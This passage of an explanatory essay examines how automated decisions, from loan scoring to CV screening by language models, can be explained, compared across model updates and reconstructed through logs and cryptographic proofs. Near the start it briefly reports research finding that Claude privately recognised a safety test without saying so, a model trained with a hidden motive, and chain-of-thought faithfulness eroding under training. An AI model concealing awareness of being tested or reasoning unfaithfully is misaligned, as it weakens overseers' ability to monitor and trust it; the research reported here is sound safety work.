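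Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn a model's activations into ordinary sentences using two modified copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation.

In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, these texts showed signs that the model had recognised the test in 16 per cent of cases, although its written output never mentioned being tested. In another experiment, an automated investigator tried to identify a motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with this method, compared with less than 3 per cent with other tools.

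The method could help an employer investigate a suspicious refusal, but it could not prove the reason for it. The texts sometimes contain invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the original conversation. Anyone can catch these by checking the conversation, but false statements about the model's internal reasoning are much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements, and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation.

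Other tools have different weaknesses. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that a *probe*, a small model trained to detect a concept in activations, may find information that the network never uses. Copying activations from one run into another can show where relevant information lies without showing what it is. To support a claim that race affected a decision, an investigator would need to find the suspected representation of race, change it, and see whether the decision changed.

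### The case for reading the reasons anyway

Written reasons can be informative even if they are incomplete. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what it will do next. They took 18 models' answers to questions about matters such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without its explanation. The measure was:

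gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 78 per cent, it removes 8 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 27 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about the model that outsiders lack.

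*Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment in which the right explanation was known. Researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between options, such as apartments, on behalf of invented characters. Each character gave randomly chosen weights to the options' features. When asked for those weights, the models reported them with moderate accuracy.

But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

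Mayne and colleagues found that most misleading explanations did not involve protected traits. In the income task, they were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when the person's race or sex did. This is compatible with the hiring results, because a useful explanation can miss a small bias. An account of how Claude Sonnet 4 weighed income and debt might predict nearly all its loan decisions but omit the religious preference that shifted approval rates by 3.7 percentage points.

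Written reasoning should reveal more about a decision when the model cannot do the task without it. Arcuschin and colleagues cite an argument by Emmons and colleagues that when a task is complex enough, the chain of thought is a necessary part of the computation. If a model has to add up an applicant's debts across 30 accounts, it may need to write down the subtotals, and a reader can find an account that it counted twice. Judging whether the total is too high may need no written steps, so a preference can affect that judgment without appearing in the text. Karvonen and Marks likewise think that CV screening is a task in which models can easily give plausible reasons that did not affect the decision.

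OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability*, warns that this advantage may be fragile when training methods change or models grow. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites some evidence of the problem, from research in which training models only to reach correct answers lowered the faithfulness of their reasoning by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

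## Why does updating a model make its past decisions harder to explain?

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual searches all work by running a model on altered inputs, so they explain whichever version the lender runs. If the lender has replaced the version that made a decision, its staff can produce an explanation that is accurate for the new version but may not apply to the original decision.

Suppose the lender that refused the applicant with an income of £30,000, one missed payment and one year at her address later retrains its model. Version 2 calculates:

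score = 3 × income − 5 × missed payments + 0.5 × years at address

Income is still measured in tens of thousands of pounds, and the lender still approves anyone who scores 8 or more. The average applicant again earns £40,000, has missed no payments and has lived at the same address for five years. The table compares the two versions on her original application.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
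| Her score | 4, refused | 4.5, refused |
| Average applicant's score | 13 | 14.5 |
| Points she loses through income | 2 | 3 |
| Points she loses through the missed payment | 3 | 5 |
| Points she loses through time at address | 4 | 2 |
| Her score without the missed payment | 7, refused | 9.5, approved |
| Her score with five years at the address | 8, approved | 6.5, refused |

Under version 1 she lost the most points for her short time at the address, but under version 2 she loses the most for the missed payment. If she asks about the original refusal and the staff use version 2 to answer, they give her the wrong reason. They are unlikely to notice, because both versions refuse her and the scores are only half a point apart.

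The error matters most when she disputes a fact. Suppose the missed payment was the bank's mistake. Version 1 would have given the corrected application 7 points and still rejected it, so the mistake did not cause the rejection. Version 2 approves the corrected application with 9.5 points, so staff who used it to check might conclude that the mistake did. Suppose instead that she had lived at her address for five years and the lender had recorded one. Version 1 would have approved the correct application, so this mistake did cause the rejection. Staff who checked with version 2 would get 6.5 points and reject her complaint.

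The update also makes advice based on version 1 wrong. Under version 1, the lender could truthfully have told her that she would be approved once she had lived at the address for five years. But if she waits four more years and reapplies under version 2, she scores 6.5 and the lender refuses her again.

### How models change

Developers update a model mainly because dataset shift makes it less accurate. Hatherley distinguishes three ways to update. In conventional updating, developers occasionally fix problems that users or an audit reveal. In dynamic updating, they monitor the model constantly but still release separate updates. In continuous updating, they monitor the model, collect data and retrain it in a permanent cycle. A lender that updates occasionally might use three versions in ten years, while one that updates continuously could refuse an applicant on Monday and be using a different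 version when the applicant complains on Friday.

Copies of the same product can also become different from each other. Hatherley imagines a doctor who works at two hospitals and sees two patients with the same symptoms and history. Each hospital has retrained the diagnostic system on its own patients, and the two copies give different diagnoses. He calls differences between copies *synchronic variation* and changes in one system over time *diachronic evolution*. An investigator may therefore need to know the hospital as well as the date to identify which model produced a past diagnosis.

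Updating a model does not always improve it. Hatherley cites research by Shen and colleagues in which adding training data sometimes lowered a model's overall accuracy, or its accuracy for the group it already served worst. Even training on the same records in a different order can produce a substantially different model.

### Training, inference and update opacity

Hatherley takes two kinds of opacity from earlier work by Søgaard and adds one of his own:

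- *Training opacity* means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's parameters.
- *Inference opacity* means that they cannot say why the model gives a particular output for a particular input.
- *Update opacity* means that they cannot say why the current version gives one output for an input when an earlier version gave another.

The loan formulas have no inference opacity, because anyone can work out a score by hand. They have no update opacity either, because anyone can compare the two formulas and see why the applicant's score rises from 4 to 4.5. Her income now adds 3 more points, her missed payment subtracts 2 more, and her year at the address adds half a point less. But the formulas don't show why a missed payment now subtracts 5 points instead of 3. That depends on the new loan records and what the learning algorithm did with them. Nobody could make even the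 simple comparison of scores by reading two neural networks with a million parameters each.

Using the wrong version is a separate problem from update opacity. A lender that has kept version 1 can use it to explain the old refusal without understanding version 2. Update opacity becomes a problem when someone asks why the result has changed. The woman whose score rose from 0.81 to 0.87, while her bank lowered its threshold from 0.85 to 0.80, might reasonably ask this. Either change alone would have got her the loan. The bank's managers can explain why they lowered the threshold, but perhaps nobody there can explain why her score went up.

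The definition in *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) covers more than retraining. It includes changes to thresholds, data processing or the screen on which staff read the output, since these can also alter results or what they mean. The paper names three reasons people may lack the information they need about a change: nobody recorded it, it is in documents that the user cannot access or has no time to read, or it is too technical to use. The bank's complaints staff could face all three problems.

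### Human experts change their minds too

Hatherley considers the objection that this is a double standard. An expert may give different advice about similar cases a few months apart, and doctors don't always know why the clinical guidelines they follow have changed. He agrees that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, recommendations on protective equipment in health care kept changing without clear reasons, and doctors became confused and distrustful.

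He still thinks machine learning systems are a greater concern than human experts. People can ask an expert why the advice has changed. Experts' judgments also change less when they learn something small, while a minor update can greatly change a model's outputs. Users tend to defer to automated advice, and one system can influence millions of decisions at once.

The point about scale is hard to dispute. The point about asking people for their reasons is weaker when the decision is old. A loan officer may have forgotten her reasons or may supply better ones in hindsight, and the lender can't question her as she was last year. But a lender that has kept version 1 can run it again and get the same 4 points. Guidelines are perhaps a fairer comparison than experts, because a doctor can read the old and new editions side by side, as the applicant could with the two loan formulas.

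### Equally accurate, but about different people

Retraining a lending model can reverse its decisions even if the borrowers have not changed, because equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person. This is called *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose two versions of a model are each right about 900 of 1,000 applicants. Their predictions are identical if they make the same 100 mistakes. But if they share only 40 mistakes, each makes 60 that the other avoids, so their predictions differ for 120 people. Reporting only that accuracy stayed at 90 per cent would not reveal these differences.

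*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found such conflicts in several medical tasks, where models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave different predictions for the same patient. More flexible models disagreed less because they were more accurate. By the same arithmetic as in the lending example, two models that are each wrong about 10 per cent of people can disagree about at most 20 per cent, while two that are each wrong about 2 per cent can disagree about at most 4 per cent.

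*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites work by Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun in which predictions varied most near the decision boundary, and the variation disproportionately affected members of minority groups. Applicants just above or below the lender's threshold are therefore the most likely to get a different answer after an update.

For these people, even a perfect explanation of version 1 shows only why that model refused them, not why the lender used it instead of an equally accurate model that would have approved them. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity* calls this a "crisis of justifiability", a phrase from Black, Raghavan and Barocas. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes measuring how much equally accurate models conflict about each person. According to the paper, models that conflict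 strongly about a person arguably cannot make a reliable prediction about that person, however accurate they are overall. This does not settle whether the decision should be reversed.

### Advice that stops working

Counterfactual advice usually takes time to follow, and the lender may change the model in the meantime. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) was the first study of how updates affect such advice. It tested models retrained on data from a later period, data from a different place, and corrected data. In all three situations, advice that would have worked under the old model could fail under the new one.

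Much smaller changes can have the same effect. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021) generated advice from one model, then checked it against 100 models trained with one record removed and another 100 trained from different random starting values. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) lists it among several studies in which ordinary variation between training runs invalidated earlier advice, sometimes without any change in the data.

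Advice can also fail when the model hasn't been updated. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) kept the model fixed and let applicants' circumstances follow trends over time. Advice still became less reliable, especially when the trends were stronger. If the loan applicant misses another payment while she waits for her fifth year at the address, version 1 gives her only 5 points. The threshold can also move when places are limited. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) considers rejected candidates who all improve as advised and reapply at the same time. They and a strong newcomer raise the score needed for a place, and one of them is rejected again.

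Advice can even stop working because people follow it. König and colleagues imagine a company that screens applicants for programming jobs and has learned that good programmers tend to be active on GitHub, a site where people share code. If the company advises rejected applicants to post code more often, many may use tools that post automatically. GitHub activity would then be a poor predictor of skill, and a retrained model would no longer use it. Advising applicants to get a master's degree is safer, because studying makes people better programmers. König and colleagues recommend advising people to change the causes of the outcome rather than its symptoms.

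König and colleagues tested this with simulated applicants, including some based on a real dataset of students' college grades. In the college setting, the acceptance rate among people who had followed standard counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80 per cent after retraining. It did not fall for people whose advice was limited to causes. The drop was this large partly because the researchers made symptoms easier to change than causes, which led the standard methods to recommend changing symptoms.

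Advice about causes can also fail, as another of their examples shows. Suppose a company accepts any group in which at least half the people are qualified. Of 800 original applicants, 400 have a degree, and 220 of those are qualified, so the model accepts people with degrees. The company advises rejected applicants to get a degree, and 200 of them do. The degree helps, but these people are less able to work independently, which the records don't show, and only 36 of them become qualified. When the company retrains the model on all 1,000 records, 256 of the 600 people with degrees are qualified, or 43 per cent. The new model therefore rejects everyone with a degree, including those who had one from the start.

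Something similar could explain version 2 of the loan model. Living at one address for a long time is probably more a sign of a settled life than a cause of repayment. If many refused applicants avoided moving only to raise their scores, the lender's next batch of records would show a weaker link between time at an address and repayment, and retraining might well halve the points for each year.

Lenders can build a margin into their advice in case the model changes. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced a method that looks for advice that would still work if the model shifted, and tested it on lending and education data. But safer advice tends to require more of the applicant, as *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) notes. An income of £40,000 and three years at the address would have brought approval under both versions of the loan model, with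 8 and 8.5 points. By the distance measure with a typical spread of four years for addresses, that change is one and a half times as large as staying at the address for five years. The lender could not have known when it gave the advice whether the extra effort would be necessary.

### Do old explanations still fit the new model?

A stored explanation may be all that remains of an old decision, so it is useful to know how well it describes the model's successor. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, measured this for fraud detection. He trained a detector on the earliest 60 per cent of a public dataset of transactions and divided the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 transactions each. The detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the records at random and gives a high score to transactions that take few splits to isolate. Between 54 and 70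 per cent of the features had a different distribution in the later windows (covariate shift), but Ozechi's tests found no change in how the features related to fraud (concept shift).

To test an explanation, he replaced the five features it ranked highest with typical values and measured how far the detector's score moved.

| Features replaced | Average change in the retrained detector's score |
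|---|---|
| Top five in the retrained detector's own explanation | 3.6% to 4.1% |
| Top five in the original detector's explanation | 2.7% to 3.0% |
| Five chosen at random | about 0.2% |

The old explanations had 72 to 77 per cent of the effect of the new ones. They were less faithful to the retrained detectors, but far better than chance, and the gap did not grow from one window to the next. Explanations also lost some of their effect without any update. When the original detector was used to explain its own scores, the effect of the top five features fell from 3.5 to 3.2 per cent between the first window and the last.

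This evidence is modest because Ozechi used one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method, and the effects are small in absolute terms. Even the best explanations moved the score by only about 4 per cent. The paper also describes the retraining inconsistently. In the methods section, each new detector learns from a single window, but in the results section, it learns from all the data up to that window. A detector trained on all the data would share most of its training records with the original, so old explanations should fit it better. The gap might be larger for a detector trained only on recent transactions.

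We can also infer little about any one person from an average of three quarters. For the loan applicant, the old explanation puts the three features in the wrong order for version 2, although both versions refuse her with nearly equal scores. Sengupta and colleagues' reliability measure rates explanations higher when they stay the same between neighbouring versions, so it would count this necessary change as a fault.

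### The people who work with the model

An update can also disrupt what users have learned from experience about when to rely on a model's advice and when to overrule it. According to Hatherley, experiments by Bansal and colleagues found that this disruption could sharply reduce the joint performance of people and model, which recovered only as the users adjusted. A more accurate model can therefore lead to worse decisions for a while. Hatherley expects users to take longer to adjust when they cannot tell what has changed.

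Ferrario and Hatherley give an invented example from emergency stroke care. A system recommends whether to treat patients on the spot, transfer them to a specialist centre or keep them under observation. After the hospitals upgrade their scanners' software, the provider retrains the system. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the system recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline recommendations flip more often. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the change keeps a patient under observation who should have been transferred. The provider can show that the system met its requirements throughout, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew how the system behaved after the update.

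A full explanation of that decision would have to cover both the version of the model in use at the time and what the doctor believed about the system. The doctor had formed those beliefs over eight months with the previous version.

### Update notices

Telling users about every update would give them too many notices, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for deciding which updates to report. The provider measures several aspects of the system at launch and again after each update. If the total difference from launch exceeds a set limit, the provider must notify users. Doctors might see a short banner warning that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, while auditors would get a full record.

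Suppose the provider tracks accuracy and the share of over-75s whom the system recommends for transfer. At launch these are 0.90 and 0.30, and after an update they are 0.91 and 0.38. The differences add up to 0.09, so if the limit is 0.05, the provider has to notify the doctors. If it had tracked only accuracy, the difference would have been 0.01 and the doctors would have heard nothing, so the rule works only if someone measures the right groups.

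Because the rule compares each version with the system at launch, a series of small updates will eventually add up to a change that requires a notice. But if the next update brought the transfer share back to 0.30, the system would again be close to its state at launch and the rule would require no notice, even though the doctors had just got used to 0.38. Comparing each version with the previous one as well would catch this change, but it would also produce more notices.

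Hatherley had earlier discussed a similar idea, *update cards* that describe each new version's performance, training data and known weaknesses. He points out that developers often neglect to revise their documentation, that a card for every update becomes impractical if updates come every other day, and that extra reading burdens people who are already busy. Such documents also describe a model's general characteristics, not its reasons for a particular decision. The lender's staff could learn from a dated notice that version 2 treats missed payments differently, but not how much the missed payment counted against this applicant under version 1.

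### Explanations that compare versions

Hatherley argues that ordinary post hoc explanations cannot reduce update opacity, because each one describes a single version of the model. He suggests developing *bi-factual* explanations, which address two actual outcomes, such as a refusal under version 1 and an approval under version 2.

If both versions are available, the simplest approach is to explain each one and subtract one explanation from the other. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) does this with feature attributions. For the loan applicant, the result depends on what she wants explained.

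| Feature | Change in her points relative to the average applicant | Change in her own score |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −1 | +3 |
| Missed payment | −2 | −2 |
| Time at address | +2 | −0.5 |
| Total | −1 | +0.5 |

Her score went up after the update because of her income. Subtracting the attributions, as in the middle column, suggests instead that the update hurt her through her income, because the gap between her and the average earner now lowers her score by 3 points instead of 2. The totals differ by 1.5 because the average applicant's score rose by that much. As with a single version, each column is a correct answer to a different question.

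Hemmat and Fatemi checked for this mismatch between the change in attributions and the change in output. They compared 45 pairs of models on three small standard datasets of tumours, wines and handwritten digits. When the two versions differed only cosmetically, the method often found the same top ten features and no mismatch. For logistic regression, a simple weighted model, the attributions changed by an average total of 4.2 units and the mismatch was 0.5. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the attributions changed by 36.2 units and the mismatch was 29.6, so subtracting one version's attributions from the other's poorly explained why the output had changed. The paired models differed in their settings, not their training data, whereas a lender usually updates its model because it has new data.

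Another approach searches for statements that hold across versions. State and colleagues designed REASONX to handle several models in one query, and in their comparison with 16 related methods, it is the only one that offers explanations over time and across models. It represents each decision tree as a set of linear conditions. Each version of the loan model is a tree with a single condition, so REASONX could in principle look for the smallest change that satisfies both conditions. If the missed payment stays on her record, that change is to an income of £37,500 and three and a half years at the address, which scores exactly 8 under each version. For a neural network, REASONX would need a separate imitation tree for each version, and an apparent difference between versions might come from the imitations.

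Both tools need the old version of the model, or a good imitation of it, and cannot include a version that does not exist yet. Hatherley adds that comparisons between complicated models will be approximations, like other post hoc explanations, and could give users false confidence.

### Updates that preserve past behaviour

Developers can also limit how much an update changes in the first place. Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

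compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose version A is right about 900 of 1,000 people and its replacement, version B, is right about 920. If B is right about 855 of the 900 that A got right, its compatibility with A is 95 per cent. B corrects 65 of A's mistakes but makes 45 new ones, so 110 decisions change for a net gain of 20 correct ones. Developers could choose an update that reverses fewer decisions, but Bansal and colleagues found that greater compatibility tends to reduce the improvement in performance. A model kept close to its predecessor may also adapt less well to the dataset shift that prompted the update.

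Calculating the score requires knowing which decisions were right. Hatherley gives the example of sepsis, for which doctors have no universally agreed definition or test. A lender also has difficulty knowing which of its refusals were right.

Compatibility also depends on a model's results, not its reasons. If the loan applicant would have defaulted, both versions were right to refuse her, and her case would count as compatible even though the main reason for the refusal changed from her address to her missed payment.

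Because each remedy has such limits, Hatherley concludes that models people can understand directly may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions until something better is available. He notes that they are often as accurate as opaque ones, and that a small loss of accuracy might be worth accepting if people make better decisions with a model they can follow. The loan formulas support him on update opacity, since anyone who has both can see what changed, though staff who have only version 2 cannot.

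## What must be kept so that a decision can be reconstructed?

Staff who have only version 2 of the loan model can still prove that the lender refused the applicant if they have a reliable dated copy of the refusal letter. Proving what the lender decided is the easiest part of reconstructing a decision. Running the decision again requires everything that could have affected the result. Explaining it usually also requires the comparison point from that time, such as the average applicant's details, because today's average may be different.

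| What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood that day | The credit file has changed, so the rerun uses different facts |
| Model version | Staff run its successor |
| Preprocessing, the code that turns raw facts into features | The same facts reach the model as different numbers |
| Threshold | Staff can reproduce the score but not the decision |
| Prompt and any documents the system looked up, for a language model | The model works from a different text |
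| Random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices | The model chooses differently |
| Software and hardware details | The computer rounds differently |
| Human steps | A loan officer's override looks like the model's decision |

Losing a single item can make a reconstruction wrong. Suppose a man earns £35,000, has missed no payments and has lived at his address for seven months. The lender's preprocessing code counted only completed years at an address, so he scored 7 points and was refused. The lender has kept his application, version 1 and the threshold of 8, but has lost the code. Staff assume that the code rounded seven months to the nearest year, which gives him 7 + 1 = 8 points and an approval. The refusal then looks as if someone overrode the model or tampered with the record, although nobody did.

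*Beyond Explainability* (Burt, Shirrell and colleagues), a guide to managing the risks of machine learning, recommends an inventory of all the models an organisation uses. Its checklist covers whether developers can replicate a model, both as it is now and as they first deployed it, and how they could recreate the training data. A lender that has saved a model's parameters can rerun a decision without the training data, but it may need the data to find out why the parameters had those values.

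Systems that act in several steps need a longer record. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) call this record "decision–action lineage" in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. It runs from the source data through retrieval, recommendation and decision to the action and its effects, with an entry each time one AI agent hands work to another.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

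Even a complete record may not be enough to reproduce a language model's answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually picks one partly at random. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer.

In practice, rerunning a model on the same input often doesn't give the same output. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

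The differences begin with rounding. Computers usually store a model's numbers in *floating point*, a format that keeps a limited number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 3.4 to 1,230, it gets 1,233.4, which it rounds back to 1,230. Adding another 3.4 has no effect either. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 6.8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,236.8, which it rounds to 1,240.

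The order of addition changes because servers process several customers' requests together, in a *batch*. The size of the batch affects how the software divides up long sums, so each customer's result depends slightly on how busy the server is. Repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time, so Thinking Machines Lab rejects engineers' common explanation that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order.

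Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. But if a model that screens CVs gives "yes" and "no" almost equal probability, other customers' traffic could determine whether a candidate gets an interview. A model that reasons at length before it answers has more chances to diverge, because it generates more tokens.

The lab rewrote the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 replies in a test with a smaller model. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang, a program for running language models, now has a deterministic mode that builds on this work.

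These fixes do not guarantee the same answer on a different chip or with a different software version. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) measures how outputs diverge across hardware, software and numerical precision. An employer should therefore save the model's original output, along with any reasoning it can obtain, rather than rely on regenerating it.

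### When someone else holds the model

An employer that uses a provider's model over the internet can save its prompt and the reply, but the provider holds nearly everything else needed to reconstruct a decision. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) includes the weights (the model's parameters), number formats, hidden prompts, text templates and sampling rule in a hosted model's configuration. The provider could switch to a smaller model or store the weights less precisely, and the employer might not notice from the replies. The model name in the employer's log is therefore only the provider's claim about which model ran.

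Once a provider retires a model, customers can no longer rerun its decisions themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its policy at that time also promised customers at least 60 days' notice before a model was retired. Preserved weights could make a later investigation possible, but the commitment gave customers no right to run them. An employer could use the notice period to rerun disputed cases. To be able to rerun cases after that, it could negotiate access to old versions or choose a model with downloadable weights and store its own copy.

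### Sealing the rule in advance

A complete log proves little if its owner can rewrite it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, point out that logs are ordinary files, which someone can alter to describe events that never happened. Their remedy uses a *cryptographic commitment*, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. A published commitment reveals nothing about the document inside, but its owner cannot later substitute a different document. A lender would use commitments as follows:

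1. Before it considers any applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its decision rule, including the code, parameters and threshold.
2. For each application, it makes one commitment to the inputs and another to the outcome.
3. It produces a *zero-knowledge proof* that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed inputs, gives the sealed outcome. Anyone can check the proof, but it reveals neither the rule nor the inputs.
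4. If the applicant sues, a court can order the lender to reveal the contents and check them against the commitments.

The first step prevents a lender from swapping a discriminatory rule for a neutral one after a complaint. But commitments alone would not stop the lender from committing to a meaningless file or destroying the key needed to open the commitment. A court would then know that the lender had misbehaved but not how, though it might assume the worst. The zero-knowledge proof addresses this because the lender cannot produce one from a meaningless file.

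Using the same commitment for every applicant also shows that the lender applied one rule to all of them. A lender that retrains its model would need to publish a new commitment for each version, and the publication dates would help show which version was in force.

Random choices need extra protection because an operator could rerun a program until they got a result they liked. Kroll and colleagues discuss the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards 50,000 permanent residence visas a year. Its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could replay the draw. The researchers propose generating every random choice from one recorded seed. This seed could combine numbers from a public ceremony with a number the State Department committed to beforehand. Auditors could then repeat the draw, and the department could not pick a convenient seed. It would still be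 difficult to prove that the department had not added fictitious applicants.

### Proofs for language models

A zero-knowledge proof for the three-term loan formula would need little computation, but a large language model performs billions of calculations for every token. zkLLM was the first system to prove the output of a model with 13 billion parameters. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), it took up to 15 minutes for a sequence of 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for zkLLM with a model of 7 billion parameters. It also presents a protocol that takes milliseconds but produces a larger proof, about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. As of September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product.

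Two much faster research systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Anthropic demonstrated it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses 16.15 billion of them for each token. In *Sable*, a paper on a competing system, Solberg (2026) gives FlashProve's speed as about 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip. That is about nine seconds for each 1,024-token passage when FlashProve handles 24 passages together. By default, however, each proof checks only the one token after the passage. Song reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to process the same text.

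Sable proves every token of a reply, including the random choices and where the reply stops. Proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents in computing. Unlike FlashProve, Sable does not fully conceal the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

Both systems replace floating point with whole-number arithmetic, which removes the rounding problem but changes some of the model's answers. On a standard set of texts, Sable's version had the same most probable token as the original model at 86.3 per cent of positions. If an employer used the original model to make a decision but the whole-number version to generate the proof, the proof could be valid but show a different decision from the one the employer made.

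Song tries to avoid this by checking random samples of the calculations that the provider actually ran, within a tolerance for rounding. So far Song has reported a complete proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which took 450 seconds. At the method's default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in a reply and still pass, so the check gives little protection to a candidate whose interview depends on the last word of a long answer.

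### A valid proof of an unfair rule

A proof that the lender applied its rule does not establish that the rule was fair or that the inputs were correct. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a program can match its specification even if the specification is unlawful or socially unacceptable. The imaginary company whose managers hired women only if they had high marks could seal that rule and prove that it had applied it to every candidate. If the bank recorded a missed payment by mistake and sealed it with the rest of the application, the proof would still be valid.

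Kroll and colleagues suggest that a proof could also test a property of the rule, for example that changing an applicant's sex would not change the score. The company's career-break model would pass this test because it does not use sex, yet it recommends 36 men and 24 women from equally suited groups. Kim (2017) argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to their article, that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code. Constraints chosen in advance therefore cannot guarantee that a system is unbiased. The commitment does give investigators a fixed rule to test, which the lender cannot improve unnoticed before they arrive.

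### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires conventional logs, not cryptographic proofs. Its record-keeping rules apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to services, such as credit scoring. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The Act sets different retention periods for the logs and for the documents that describe the system.

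| Record | Who must keep it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs under the organisation's control | The system's provider and the organisations that use it | Six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise |
| Technical documentation | The provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |

Banks keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires of them, so a different period may apply.

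None of these duties applies yet. Matuszczyk, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *From Bias to Accountability*, expected the high-risk rules to take full effect in August 2027, but the EU has since postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, 2 August 2028.

Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough. If a rejected job candidate reads about a fault in the software ten months after her application, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the log. Even a lawful log may lack details needed to rerun the decision, such as the random seed or the documents the system looked up, because for most high-risk systems the Act describes the purposes of logging but does not list the fields to record. The documentation kept for ten years describes the system, but the Act does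 not expressly require a runnable copy of every version.

### The case against keeping everything

Trade secrecy is a reason to restrict access to records, but a weak reason to destroy them. Kroll and colleagues accept that a lender may need to hide its formula from competitors and from applicants who might manipulate their answers. The cryptographic commitments they propose allow this, because a court can still examine the formula under a confidentiality order.

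How much storage the lender needs depends on what it keeps. Version 1 of the loan model consists of three coefficients and a threshold. A language model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100 versions would need 6.4 terabytes. Proofs can take up far more. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 mebibytes, so a million of them would fill about 141 terabytes. Keeping old chips and software working may be harder than storing the files.

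Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping a complete record of a loan decision, because the record contains a person's income, debts and payment history. EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. Cryptographic commitments do not resolve this conflict, since a court can check the sealed inputs only if the lender still has them. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) proposes records that an organisation cannot backdate but can delete accountably. This would make it harder for an organisation to disguise the destruction of evidence as routine deletion, but the evidence would still be lost.

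A lender can reduce the conflict by setting separate retention periods for models and applications. The loan formula contains no applicant's details, so the lender could keep every version indefinitely. It could delete each application once the time for complaints and lawsuits has passed. Until then, it has to keep every applicant's financial details, including those of the many who will never complain, because it cannot tell in advance which decisions someone will need to reconstruct.

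## What does the law entitle a person to be told?

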